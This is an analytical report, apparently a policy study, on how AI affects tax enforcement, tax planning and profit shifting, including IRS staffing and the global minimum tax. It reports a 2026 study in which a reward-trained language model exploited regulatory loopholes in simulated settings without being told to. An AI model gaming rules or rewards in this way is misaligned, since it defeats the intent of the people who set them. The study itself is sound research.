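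Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue was 12 percent higher in the first five months of fiscal 2026 than a year earlier. At fiscal 2025's average monthly rate, that would be about $4.7 billion more. Bisignano told senators that the five largest cases had brought in about $2 billion, so a handful of cases may account for much of the rise. Cases that large usually take years, and the IRS probably began them when it had more staff. Revenue rose despite the staff cuts, but this doesn't show that AI made up for them.

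At an April 2026 hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked how the IRS's division for large businesses was coping with 19 percent fewer staff, and Bisignano credited technology, FedScoop reported. The best evidence for his claim may be that the division started more audits of companies with at least $250 million in assets, beating its fiscal 2025 target. However, managers could have achieved this by moving staff from other work, and starting an audit is much easier than finishing one.

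In the Italian simulation, better selection raised detected evasion by 39 percent. As a rough guide, if the IRS did 30 percent fewer audits but detected 39 percent more evasion per audit, it would detect 97 percent as much as before, so the gain would almost offset the cut. The IRS should expect a smaller gain, since it has scored returns statistically for decades.

The Italian results also suggest that an authority facing a cut loses little if it drops its worst audits first, since the weakest tenth of audits had found only 3 percent of the evasion. The IRS does not seem to have done this consistently. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell almost as much as audits of individuals in general, although they bring in far more per dollar spent.

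### New hires and future budgets

In early 2026 the IRS got special permission to hire 8,000 people quickly, after its head of personnel warned the Treasury in a memo that staff shortages were putting the tax filing season at risk. NOTUS's *The IRS Cut Staff. Now It’s Rushing to Hire Thousands* (2026) quotes from the memo. By October the agency had hired more than 4,000 people, but its total headcount had hardly changed, presumably because other employees kept leaving.

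Most of the new jobs are for clerks and for staff who answer taxpayers' questions or process returns. These hires will do little to increase the number of audits, but they may keep enforcement from losing more staff, since the IRS had been filling gaps in taxpayer services with employees from other divisions.

Detecting fraud also depends on people who are not auditors. The IRS unit that stops fraudulent refunds before they go out had lost 18 percent of its staff by May 2025. TIGTA estimates in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (Hill, 2025) that this could let nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds through in the next filing season. The unit stopped 99 percent of the fraudulent returns it identified in 2025, saving more than $2 billion.

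Budget plans put nearly all of the reduction in IRS enforcement staff in fiscal 2026, with only a slight decline the year after. Counting staff paid from all sources, the IRS expects the equivalent of 29,718 full-time enforcement workers in fiscal 2026, down from 43,479 the year before, and 28,582 in fiscal 2027. The Reuters report describes the enforcement arm as losing about 5,000 employees going into 2026 and another 5,000 the year after, but those figures cover only staff paid from the annual budget. Total enforcement spending would fall by 5 percent in fiscal 2027, despite a proposed 18 percent cut to the annual enforcement budget, because the IRS plans to put $1 billion of user fees toward enforcement.

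Technology funding is a bigger question for the AI-first plan. The 2022 law still provides the IRS with over $2 billion a year for modernization in fiscal 2026 and 2027, but the IRS expects that money to run out in fiscal 2028. In fiscal 2025 it canceled about $2 billion of planned technology spending, mostly one-time costs, and by May it had lost a quarter of its technology staff. If the new systems take longer than planned, the IRS could run out of money for them before they have replaced much work.

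### What the lost audits are worth

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research center, estimated in early 2025 that cutting 22,000 IRS employees would cost the government $198 billion between 2026 and 2035, after subtracting the savings from employing fewer people. It estimated that cutting 43,000 would cost $286 billion. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the IRS lost 28,312 employees between January 2025 and March 2026, which is closer to the smaller cut.

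The smaller estimate works out at about $900,000 a year for each employee, which is plausible. IRS managers had estimated that the 14 people freed for audit work by one AI model could each assess nearly $1.9 million a year, and the average over the whole agency should be lower because most employees don't do audits. Audit and collection lost 9,700 people, far more than the 14 the model freed.

The Budget Lab also estimated that the smaller cut could reduce revenue by $1.9 trillion over the decade, nearly ten times as much, if people became less honest because they expected fewer audits. This figure is far more speculative. It implies an average loss of $190 billion a year, more than a quarter of the IRS's latest estimate of the gross tax gap, and nobody has yet measured whether taxpayers' behavior has changed.

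The return on enforcement spending depends heavily on what the money buys. The estimate in the previous section was more than $12 for each extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected the whole $80 billion for the IRS to raise about $180 billion over ten years, or $2.25 per dollar. The lower figure makes sense because much of the $80 billion was for work such as answering the phone and updating computer systems, and new auditors need time to learn the job.

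These returns are a high bar for Bessent's claim that AI is a better investment than agents. The IRS's two main AI units spent $58 million in fiscal 2024, which would have to bring in almost $700 million to match an extra $12 per dollar. The clearest gain TIGTA had found by 2025 was the $26.1 million a year from those 14 employees. The comparison is a little unfair, since many AI projects have nothing to do with audits and others were unfinished. AI may also become a much better investment once a model is running, because scoring another million tax returns costs very little. But someone still has to pursue what the models find, so an additional auditor becomes more valuable as the models improve.

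### Other authorities

The American experience combines AI with deep cuts, so it cannot show what AI would do for a tax authority that kept its staff. Britain is a better place to look. HMRC's losses on research claims fell sharply, but extra staff and new rules seem enough to explain the fall. HMRC's total for compliance revenue doesn't separate out the effect of AI either.

In Italy, the difficulty is getting people to pay. In the simulation, better selection added far more to the evasion detected than to the money recovered. If an Italian authority spent everything on better selection, it would soon have many unpaid bills. Automated letters like the IRS's might be a cheap way to collect some of them, but probably wouldn't be enough for people who have hidden their money or have none left.

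Senegal's tax authority had experienced inspectors but too few digital records to train a model, the opposite of the IRS's problem. An authority like this could gain more from digitizing its audit files and getting records from banks and customs than from buying a more advanced model. The IRS built up its data over decades but will need enough examiners to keep it current.

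## Whether planning or enforcement gains more from AI

AI probably helps enforcement more than planning when a taxpayer hides income, because governments hold data that can reveal it. But it probably helps planners more when she openly uses an arguable scheme, because the tax authority already knows what she did and still has to win in court. A simple model of her decision combines premises 1 and 2 and shows how much enforcement would have to improve to offset cheaper advice.

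### When a scheme is worth trying

Suppose a scheme saves a taxpayer S dollars in tax and the advice costs c dollars. There is a chance x that the authority both examines her return and defeats the scheme. In that case she has to pay the tax after all, plus a penalty P. Her average gain is

S − x(S + P) − c

If she cares only about money, she uses the scheme whenever this is above zero. To deter her, the authority has to raise x to (S − c) ÷ (S + P).

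If the scheme saves $100,000, the penalty is $20,000 and the advice costs $60,000, an x of 33 percent is enough. If AI cuts the cost of advice to $5,000, the authority needs 79 percent. The effect depends heavily on how much tax is at stake, as this table shows for a penalty of 20 percent of the tax saved:

| Tax saved | x needed if advice costs $60,000 | x needed if advice costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
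| $20,000 | None, because the advice costs too much | 63% |
| $100,000 | 33% | 79% |
| $1 million | 78% | 83% |
| $10 million | 83% | 83% |

Advisers' fees never deterred someone who could save $10 million in tax, so AI matters to her only if it finds a scheme her advisers missed. AI makes a bigger difference to people with much less at stake, for whom the fee could outweigh the saving, and tax authorities have many more of them to examine.

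The chance x is the chance of an examination multiplied by the authority's chance of winning. Suppose the authority would win 60 percent of the time, as it would against the design-firm owner. When advice costs $60,000, the authority can deter the taxpayer saving $100,000 by examining 56 percent of the people who use the scheme. When advice costs $5,000, examining all of them would not deter her, because x would be only 60 percent. The authority would also have to raise the penalty from $20,000 to more than $58,000.

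In practice, x is often far lower. If the authority examines one user in ten, x is 6 percent, and the taxpayer saving $100,000 goes ahead even at the old fee. Cheaper advice then mainly brings in people with less to save, because the smallest saving worth pursuing falls from about $65,000 to about $5,400. If better audit selection raised x by 39 percent, the gain in detected evasion in the Italian simulation, that minimum would rise only to about $5,600.

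### Evasion, and what the model leaves out

Economists have used a similar model of evasion since Allingham and Sandmo's *Income tax evasion* (1972). In that model, a taxpayer decides how much income to report, much as an investor divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is the safe asset, because she knows the tax on it. Hidden income is the risky one, because she pays nothing if the tax authority misses it and a penalty rate above the normal tax rate if the authority finds it. With a tax rate of 40 percent and a penalty rate of 60 percent, hiding income saves her money on average if the chance of detection is below two thirds.

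An evader needs no legal opinion, so cheaper advice helps her less than it helps someone who avoids tax legally. She also has little to argue in court once the tax authority finds her hidden income.

Both models assume that people care only about money. Sandmo's *The Theory of Tax Evasion* (2005) reviews later versions that allow for a social conscience. The avoidance model can treat honesty as an extra cost. If the taxpayer would give up $30,000 rather than use a scheme she considers shabby, the value of x needed to deter her at the new fee falls from 79 to 54 percent. Reputation has a similar effect on a company whose customers might object, but a smaller one on a private investor whose tax return nobody else sees.

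Liability also makes human advisers cautious. HMRC (2025) set out stronger powers to get information from advisers suspected of helping clients break the rules, and to penalize them. Since April 2026, advisers who deal with HMRC for clients have also had to register and meet minimum standards. Neither measure affects a taxpayer who gets a scheme from a chatbot and files her own return, so AI can remove the adviser's caution as well as the adviser's fee.

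Britain also plans a criminal offense of recklessly making untrue statements about direct taxes, according to KPMG (2026). This might cover someone who files whatever a chatbot tells her without checking it. It would not deter the design-firm owner, because everything on her return is true.

### What each side has to work with

A planner moves first and needs only one scheme that works, while the government has to defend the whole tax code. She can keep the scheme private until her client files a return, which may be more than a year after the transaction. Her firm can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out, whereas a tax authority has to follow procurement and security rules first. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) adds that private advisers can more easily afford the computing power for a large search.

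Tax planners and the government can both read the law, but only the government has data on every taxpayer. The IRS receives about 4.6 billion reports a year from third parties. In Britain, HMRC's *Better use of new and improved third party data* proposes that banks and card processors report interest and card sales without waiting for a notice, and include tax identifiers so that officials can match the reports to taxpayers. AI makes such data more useful, mostly for catching people who leave income off their returns.

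Governments can also force taxpayers to disclose schemes and change the law. A change in the law can end a scheme for everyone, including users the authority has not found, and no planner has a comparable power. But each of these responses has weaknesses, some of which AI makes worse.

### Making taxpayers report schemes

American taxpayers have to tell the IRS about "reportable transactions" or face penalties. The IRS identifies some, such as the listed transactions in the Shelter Check dataset, by their content. Others are reportable because of how the adviser sold them, for example if he asked the client to keep the details confidential or promised to refund part of his fee if the IRS won. Reporting makes an examination more likely but doesn't improve the government's chances in court.

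In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed making schemes reportable if taxpayers or advisers found them with AI. They feared that a large accounting firm would secretly build a powerful tool and use it for its best-paying clients. They limited the proposal to AI tools that the general public cannot use, so that it would not cover ordinary legal research.

That limit now looks like a serious gap. According to the extract on TaxProf Blog, the model behind their new straddle scheme was part of ChatGPT, so their own rule would have missed the scheme, although other reporting rules probably would have caught it. Without the limit, the IRS might receive reports about every routine idea from a chatbot. It would also struggle to prove that someone who reported nothing had used AI.

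Disclosure rules also depend on finding people who fail to disclose. Britain passed its rules in 2004. According to Taxation's *Powers of persuasion* (2007), HMRC needed new powers three years later to ask why a promoter had not disclosed a scheme, to enforce disclosure and to demand missing details. If a taxpayer gets a scheme from a chatbot, HMRC may have no promoter to question.

### AI-written comments on tax rules

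The IRS used to make a transaction reportable just by publishing a notice. In 2021 the Supreme Court sided with CIC Services, a tax adviser that challenged a notice about certain insurance arrangements because the IRS had not asked for public comments first. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) cites the view that this decision makes such requirements easier to challenge. It is safer for the IRS to propose a regulation, allow about two months for comments and respond to them before finalizing it.

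AI can add a lot of work to that step. In August 2023 the IRS proposed rules on digital assets and received 44,821 comments, including some from people who said they had used AI to write them. Mass campaigns are also possible without AI. A proposal on clean hydrogen that December drew almost 30,000 comments after interest groups gave their members templates. Software can group copies of a template, but AI words the same point differently for each person. Officials told GAO that they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. They have no way to identify AI-written comments and no AI tool for analyzing them.

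Officials said the flood of comments did not substantially delay the digital asset rules because they had enough staff at the time. At five minutes per comment, one person could read them all in about two working years, which a large agency can manage. Congress later overturned the part of the rules issued in December 2024, which affected the rules far more than the comments did.

The greater risk is that opponents of a rule could use AI to produce hundreds of distinct objections and then sue over any that officials overlooked. Taxpayers have already argued that some regulations are invalid because the IRS did not respond properly to comments. GAO recommended a policy for mass comments and AI-written ones, but the Treasury disagreed, saying that its existing guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible.

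Regulations may also be harder to defend since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which requires judges to decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its powers. The evidence so far is thin. The IRS won three of the first five appeals court rulings on its regulations after that decision.

### Rules against abusive schemes in general

Some rules let a government defeat a tax scheme that nobody foresaw. Under the economic substance doctrine, American courts can reject a transaction that lacks a real economic effect or a business purpose apart from saving tax. Britain and many other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement even if each step fits the wording of the law.

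These rules are well suited to AI that produces new schemes quickly, because the legislature does not have to ban each one. AI might also create useful evidence. If the design-firm owner had asked a chatbot to turn her bonus into a capital gain, a saved copy of the conversation would make it hard for her to claim a business purpose. But a more careful taxpayer would also ask the chatbot to suggest a business purpose, and save only that part of the conversation.

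Their weakness is that courts do not always agree that a scheme is abusive. Summa Holdings, an American exporter, paid commissions to a special kind of export company that Congress had exempted from income tax. The exporter's owners held that company through Roth IRAs, retirement accounts whose investments grow tax-free. The exporter deducted the commissions, and whatever reached the retirement accounts escaped further tax. The IRS argued that the commissions were really dividends to the owners, who had then put more into their accounts than the law allows. An appeals court ruled for the taxpayers in 2017 because Congress had explicitly enacted the tax breaks for both the export company and the Roth IRAs.

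AI is well suited to finding such combinations. A stricter anti-avoidance rule might stop more of them, but it would also make people less sure that they could safely use reliefs as Congress intended. In the model, a stricter rule raises x by improving the authority's chance of winning.

### Checking laws before they pass

In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues mainly proposed that Congress, the IRS and judges run their drafts through AI and fix loopholes before anyone could use them. They use a 1974 IRS ruling to show how this might have worked. The IRS ruled that if a company paid for shares in another company with its own shares, the shares it acquired had a cost of zero for tax purposes. This looked bad for taxpayers, because a low cost usually means a larger taxable gain later.

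The accounting firm PwC turned the ruling to its clients' advantage. The clients were American companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries, and they would have owed American tax if a subsidiary had paid them a dividend. They would also have owed tax if the subsidiary had bought American shares, but the amount depended on what those shares had cost for tax purposes. PwC's plan worked like this:

1. The American parent sets up a new American subsidiary.
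2. The foreign subsidiary gives the new company its cash and some of its own shares.
3. In return, it receives shares in the new company.
4. Under the 1974 ruling, those shares supposedly cost nothing, so the cash has reached the United States and the tax is zero.

The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. A check in 1974 might have shown officials that the zero could be dangerous when combined with the rule on American shares.

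Checking a draft is also much easier than searching all existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and cases, and each scheme combines two of them. Someone looking for schemes in existing law has about 5 billion pairs to try, but a new ruling creates only 100,000 new pairs. This gives the government an advantage if it checks each draft before issuing it. But if schemes combine three sources, even one new ruling creates about 5 billion new combinations.

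An expert would still have to review what the software found, and models were poor judges of schemes in the Shelter Check experiments. Blair-Stanek and colleagues would rather have false alarms than missed schemes, because human experts are good at rejecting implausible ideas. That preference is reasonable for a ruling that officials draft over several months. Congressional staff with two days to check a 900-page bill would probably have to ignore most of the alarms.

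A fix can also affect ordinary businesses. Fratrič and colleagues had their program learn a rule for identifying Double Irish structures, but about one in six of the structures the rule flagged were not the highly profitable ones it was meant to catch. They recommend restricting only the most severe cases and leaving the wording of any new law to people.

Governments would also have to want to close the loopholes. GAO examined four major tax regulations from 2020 and 2021 and found that the Treasury had not estimated the revenue effects of three of them, although its choices let more taxpayers claim a benefit. Under one rule, an investor with a $1 million gain and a $300,000 loss could postpone tax on the full $1 million instead of $700,000. The Treasury rejected GAO's advice to produce such estimates, saying that revenue does not guide its choice between alternatives. Officials who take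 that view might give little weight to an AI system's warning about lost revenue.

### Inspecting tax software

British officials can already inspect computers that hold tax records. In draft legislation from July 2026, HMRC (2026) proposes to extend this power to anything that gives access to relevant information, including a program's code, logic and logs, and data in the cloud. Officials could also require reasonable help from the software's creators. Ingham (2026), in *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations*, reports that the change should take effect in 2027 if Parliament passes the Finance Bill.

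The power would be most useful with conventional tax software. If a program applied a relief wrongly for 50,000 customers, officials could find the mistake in its code and then look for the affected returns. Officials couldn't tell from a language model's code why it gave a particular answer, so they would learn more from a record of the conversation, if someone had kept it.

HMRC says officials could use this power only where they already had a right to the information, and that current safeguards, such as tribunal approval and appeal rights, would continue. The power would therefore help them understand a return they were already checking, but not find other suspicious returns.

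Software companies may also design products that leave officials little to inspect. Recap, which makes tax software for cryptocurrency investors, says it built its product so that it would have nothing to hand over. It warns that HMRC's wider plans, which include compulsory demands to cryptocurrency services, would push British taxpayers' data to overseas providers. Recap has a commercial interest, but the warning is plausible because a taxpayer can use a foreign chatbot as easily as a British one.

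### Simulated planners and auditors

Planners adapt to these responses. After the IRS acted against a tax shelter called BOSS, promoters sold a variant that became known as Son of BOSS. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) simulated this kind of contest with a known partnership scheme.

In the scheme, Mr. Jones owns nearly all of a hotel through a chain of partnerships. If the partnerships sell the hotel for $200, he has a taxable gain of $79. To avoid tax on this gain, a family trust he controls buys the partnership share through which the hotel is held before the sale, paying with a $198 IOU it never intends to honor. A tax election then lets the trust treat its share of the hotel as having cost $198, so the sale produces no taxable gain.

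The program began with 100 sequences of transactions and 100 audit checklists. A sequence scored well if it saved tax without looking suspicious to the checklists, and a checklist scored well if it flagged sequences that saved a lot of tax. Over 100 rounds, the program kept the best of each, combined them and made random changes. Hemberg and colleagues ran three versions:

| What the checklists could detect | What happened |
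|---|---|
| Three suspicious patterns, but not the hotel scheme | The scheme emerged in 34% of runs and then took over |
| All four patterns, including the hotel scheme | The scheme could not spread |
| All four patterns, but each checklist had to ignore one | Schemes and audits kept adapting to each other |

In the third version, schemes moved toward whatever most checklists left out. They spread quickly, and the audits caught up slowly. Hemberg and colleagues added the restriction to represent limited audit resources and wanted to produce this cycle, so the result is not independent evidence that real tax systems behave this way. The contrast with the second version is more informative, because auditors there could win when they had enough resources to watch for everything at once. AI could bring a real tax authority closer to that position for known schemes, since a program can compare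 every return with every recorded pattern. With a new scheme, the situation would still resemble the first version until officials learned to recognize the scheme.

Bhattacharya (2025), in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, used language models as the planner and the auditor. The planner found variants of the same hotel scheme that were more effective than any known before. The auditor wrote increasingly specific patterns to catch them, and the advantage again moved back and forth between the two. Both simulations concern one known scheme and a small part of partnership law.

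Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a wider range of rules, from finance to immigration, in 72 simulated settings. They trained a language model by rewarding it for good results under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the program added a rule to close it. In the 32 settings based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. The untrained model found 54 percent with the same number of attempts, so training explains only part of the result. The added rules did not stop the model from finding other, subtler loopholes.

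In these simulations, the defenders could respond in the next round. Real governments are much slower. The IRS took more than three decades to withdraw the ruling that PwC used, and the 2017 Summa Holdings decision concerned a combination that had been possible since Congress created Roth IRAs in 1997. If AI lets planners replace a scheme within months, a government that needs years to change the law will collect little extra tax by detecting each scheme sooner, unless it can also defeat the scheme under existing law.

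## Profit shifting and the global minimum tax

A multinational that sells software in Berlin can often report most of the profit in Ireland, but a nurse who works in Berlin cannot choose to have Ireland tax her salary. This difference is the main reason to think, as premise 3 holds, that large companies' profits are easier to shield from tax than wages. Since 2024 governments have tried to limit profit shifting with the global minimum tax, an internationally agreed rule that tops up tax on large multinationals to 15 percent in each country where they operate.

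### How a royalty moves profit

A transfer price is the price one part of a corporate group charges another for goods, services or rights. It determines which country can tax the group's profit, but does not change the group's total profit before tax. Most countries therefore require groups to use the price that two unrelated companies would agree on.

Officials can often check whether affiliates charge each other market prices for ordinary goods. If a German factory sells tires to its Irish affiliate for €20 each while independent factories charge €50 for similar ones, the company has moved €30 of profit per tire out of Germany. Software, patents and brands are harder to price because companies rarely sell the rights to them on comparable terms. AI models are an extreme case. Developers publish what customers pay to use a model, but they hardly ever sell an outsider the exclusive right to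 market one across Europe, so that right has no market price. Its value also depends on how soon a better model will appear.

Rights are also easy to move, since a group can transfer them by contract without moving its programmers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, booked $19.2 billion of revenue in Bermuda in 2016, according to Credit Writedowns' *The missing profits of nations* (2018). Alphabet had hardly any employees there, and Bermuda's corporate tax rate was zero.

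Suppose a group earns 100 in a country that taxes profit at 25 percent. An affiliate in a country with a 5 percent rate owns the group's software and charges a royalty of 80 for its use:

| | No royalty | Royalty of 80 | Royalty of 80, with a 15% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in the customers' country | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Tax in the affiliate's country | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top-up tax | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 9 | 17 |

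The affiliate already pays 5 percent, so reaching the 15 percent minimum takes a top-up of 10 percent of the 80, or 8. Exemptions can reduce the top-up.

The affiliate has to acquire the rights to the software before it can charge for its use. If it pays full value, the group owes tax on the sale and gains much less. The group gains most when the affiliate buys the rights cheaply, before anyone can show how valuable they will become.

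### How much profit moves

No company reports how much profit it has shifted, so economists infer it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) compares foreign-owned firms with local firms in the same country. If local firms in a low-tax country earn $50 of profit for every $100 they pay in wages, and foreign-owned firms earn $500, the method treats the extra $450 as profit shifted from elsewhere.

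*The missing profits of nations*, a research summary from the EU Tax Observatory, reports that multinationals' affiliates outside tax havens are less profitable than local firms, and that local firms in havens are about as profitable as local firms elsewhere. The first finding is evidence against the explanation that multinationals earn high profits in havens because they are better businesses, and the second is evidence against the explanation that havens are good places to do business.

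Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their profits to tax havens in 2015. American groups shifted twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings. Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that returning the shifted profits to the countries they came from would raise domestic profits in high-tax EU countries by about 20 percent. Wier and Zucman later estimated the shifted share at 37 percent for 2019, barely changed despite a round of international reforms and the American tax cut of 2017.

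The 36 percent is a share of only the profits that multinationals make outside their home countries. The shifted amount, a little over $600 billion, was about 5 percent of all corporate profits in the world. Forstater (2018), responding to an early version of the study, adds that companies generate only about 54 percent of global GDP. Profit shifting is therefore smaller relative to the whole economy than the 36 percent figure suggests. But the companies that sell AI around the world are multinationals, so the 36 percent may be a better guide to how much they could shift.

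The Tax Foundation objects that the study classes competition between developed countries as evasion, which it compares to treating New Yorkers who move to Florida like people who hide money in the Cayman Islands. Much of the shifting is lawful, as the Foundation says, but governments lose the revenue either way. A more serious problem is that the method can count real productivity as shifting. An American drug factory in Ireland may earn far more per worker than an Irish pub for reasons unrelated to tax.

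Double counting can also inflate estimates of profit shifting. If an American company owns a Dutch holding company that owns an Irish affiliate, some American statistics count the Irish profit in both Ireland and the Netherlands. The accounting researchers Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson corrected for this and cut one estimate of the American revenue loss from at least 30 percent of corporate tax revenue to under 10 percent. Their correction does not apply directly to the 36 percent figure, because Tørsløv and colleagues relied mainly on other statistics. Campaigners still use large numbers. Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) puts the gain from ending profit shifting at $394 billion.

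Even if the true share were half of 36 percent, multinationals would be shifting 18 percent of their foreign profits out of the countries where they earned them. By comparison, Americans misreport about 1 percent of their wages. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to support premise 3 for multinationals, at least before the minimum tax.

### The price of Facebook's technology

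In September 2010, Facebook agreed to share the cost of developing its platform with its Irish subsidiary. Facebook kept the rights to the technology in the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary got the rights for the rest of the world, according to the U.S. Tax Court in *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The subsidiary had to pay for what Facebook had already built. It also paid for user data and marketing rights under separate licenses, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

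International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure* reports that the subsidiary paid Facebook more than $14 billion between 2010 and 2016. This money went to the high-tax country, unlike the royalty of 80 in the example. The IRS argued that the payments were too low and left too much of the profit in Ireland.

Facebook valued the existing technology at $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*, while the IRS valued it at $19.9 billion. In May 2025 the Tax Court set the value at $7.8 billion, the accounting firm Weaver reports in *A Tale of Two Wins*.

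The estimates could differ this much because the IRS's method relies on a forecast of the subsidiary's profits from the technology and a rate of return used to convert those profits into a value today. A right that earns $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion to an investor who wants a 10 percent return, but only $5 billion to one who wants 20 percent. In 2010 Facebook was six years old and had not yet sold shares to the public, so experts could defend very different forecasts.

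Facebook did far better than the IRS financially. The IRS wanted to add $13.6 billion to the company's valuation and got $1.5 billion, or 11 percent. The court found that the IRS had abused its discretion by choosing the wrong inputs, Parker Tax Publishing (2025) explains. But it accepted the IRS's method and upheld the regulations behind it under the *Loper Bright* standard, according to EY's *Tax Court rules for first time that income method is valid* (2025). The IRS can now use the method against other companies with more confidence. Bloomberg's headline presents the ruling as mostly a loss for Facebook, while Weaver sees a win for each side.

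Bloomberg noted that a second petition, on two other tax years, remained open. In April 2026 the IRS argued that the ruling does not prevent it from making periodic adjustments (Moses 2026, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*). These adjustments would let it use later results to correct the price of rights that turned out to be much more valuable than forecast. If the IRS wins this point, buying rights early and cheaply will be less attractive.

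The court ruled almost 15 years after the deal and nine years after Facebook brought the case. On that schedule, a company that moved the rights to an AI model in 2026 would learn the correct price in 2041, long after the model was obsolete. Few authorities can afford many such cases. The IRS also has to decide whether a case is worth bringing before it knows whether a judge will accept its forecast.

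### A floor of 15 percent

The global minimum tax avoids much of this argument because it is based on how much tax a group ends up paying in each country. A group with annual revenue of at least €750 million calculates its effective tax rate in each country where it operates. If the rate is below 15 percent, the group owes the difference. The country with the undertaxed profit can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If that country does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

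A low-tax country therefore has little reason to leave these profits untaxed, since another government may tax them instead. Ireland adopted a domestic top-up tax, and its government expects the minimum tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026).

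This matters greatly for premise 3. In the royalty example, the minimum tax raises the group's bill from 9 to 17, but the extra 8 goes to the affiliate's country, and the customers' country still collects 5. If automation also cost the customers' country much of its wage tax, the minimum tax would do little directly to replace it. Any benefit would have to come from groups shifting less profit. They have less reason to shift it, because the royalty now saves them 8 instead of 16, while the structure costs no less to run.

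The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosted the negotiations, estimated in 2024 that the global minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year worldwide. The estimate predates the special treatment that the United States negotiated for its companies.

The tax also exempts some profit from real activity. In 2026 a group can exempt profit equal to 9.4 percent of its payroll and 7.4 percent of its tangible assets in a country. Both rates fall to 5 percent from 2033. If the affiliate in the example had payroll of 40 and buildings and equipment worth 60, it could then exempt 5 of its 80 in profit, and the top-up would be 7.5 instead of 8.

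The exemption is small for a company whose profits come from intellectual property. Microsoft has about 6,650 employees in Ireland. If each cost $200,000 a year, the payroll part of the exemption would cover about $125 million, less than 0.3 percent of the $47 billion in profit it booked there in fiscal 2025. But AI also needs chips and buildings. An affiliate with $20 billion of data centers could exempt $1 billion of profit a year even at the 5 percent rate. A low-tax country with cheap electricity could become a better place to book AI profits than one where a company has only a registered address.

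Low-tax countries can also compete by returning some of the tax to the companies that paid it. In January 2026 negotiators agreed to treat tax incentives tied to real activity more generously, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Pillar Two Framework* (2026). Speck asks whether the minimum tax will work as intended or start another race to the bottom through incentives like these. A country that collects 15 percent and spends much of it on subsidies for the same companies follows the rules, but its real tax rate may be well below 15 percent.

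### The side-by-side arrangement

The incentive rules were part of a larger package that 147 countries and territories accepted, RSM reports. The package was mainly meant to fulfill a promise the G7 countries made to the United States in June 2025. American groups can now opt out of the two rules that let a parent company's country, or other countries, collect missing top-up tax. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the justification is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The United States was the only country that qualified for this opt-out when the package came out.

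The EU has confirmed that the side-by-side arrangement applies under its rules, but elsewhere each country has to adopt it, as Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) notes. The OECD has promised to review the system by 2029, and Skadden (2026) says the review may lead to changes.

American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes, so an American company's Irish affiliate owes 15 percent. The arrangement matters in countries without such a tax, where only American law sets a floor. That floor applies to a group's combined foreign profits, whereas the global minimum tax applies to its profits in each country separately.

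Suppose a group earns 50 in a country that taxes profit at 25 percent and 50 in a country with no corporate tax. It pays 12.5 in the first country and nothing in the second. If its parent is French, it owes a top-up of 7.5 on the untaxed profit. If its parent is American, the US tax is 12.6 on the whole 100, minus a credit for 90 percent of the 12.5 paid abroad. The group owes only 1.35 because the credit for tax paid in the first country also offsets most of the US tax on the profit in the second.

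This gives havens a reason to reconsider their top-up taxes, because a country that abolished its tax could again offer American groups a lower rate. But it would lose the revenue from those groups, and other governments would collect the top-up on the affiliates of non-American groups. Bermuda and Ireland expect large sums from the tax, so they have little incentive to abolish it soon.

The exemption also covers profits that American groups make at home. Other countries therefore cannot charge Alphabet or Meta extra tax when its American profits are taxed too lightly under the minimum tax's definitions, even if Congress adds more tax breaks.

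### Where AI companies keep their technology

Microsoft provides the most detailed public record. One of its Irish subsidiaries licenses the rest of the group to use assets that the company owns and developed. The subsidiary had revenue of $62.9 billion and a pretax profit of $33.9 billion in fiscal 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft Irish dividends top $41bn* (2025).

*Context on our country-by-country tax footprint*, by Microsoft's lawyer Bullwinkel, explains that the company released its first public country-by-country report, for fiscal 2025, under EU disclosure rules. The trade site PPC Land reports that Microsoft had $47.08 billion of profit and 6,654 employees in Ireland, or about $7.1 million of profit per employee. Microsoft's filing lists $78 million of profit and 564 employees in Austria, or about $139,000 per employee. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy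 (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, calculates that Ireland had 38 percent of Microsoft's worldwide income and 3 percent of its staff.

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid Ireland $6.5 billion of tax on $50.5 billion of profit, or about 13 percent, and paid the US federal government $6.25 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft paid more tax to Ireland than Washington last year* (2026). Companies pay the top-up to the 15 percent minimum well after the year it relates to, so the lower rate does not show that Microsoft has escaped the minimum.

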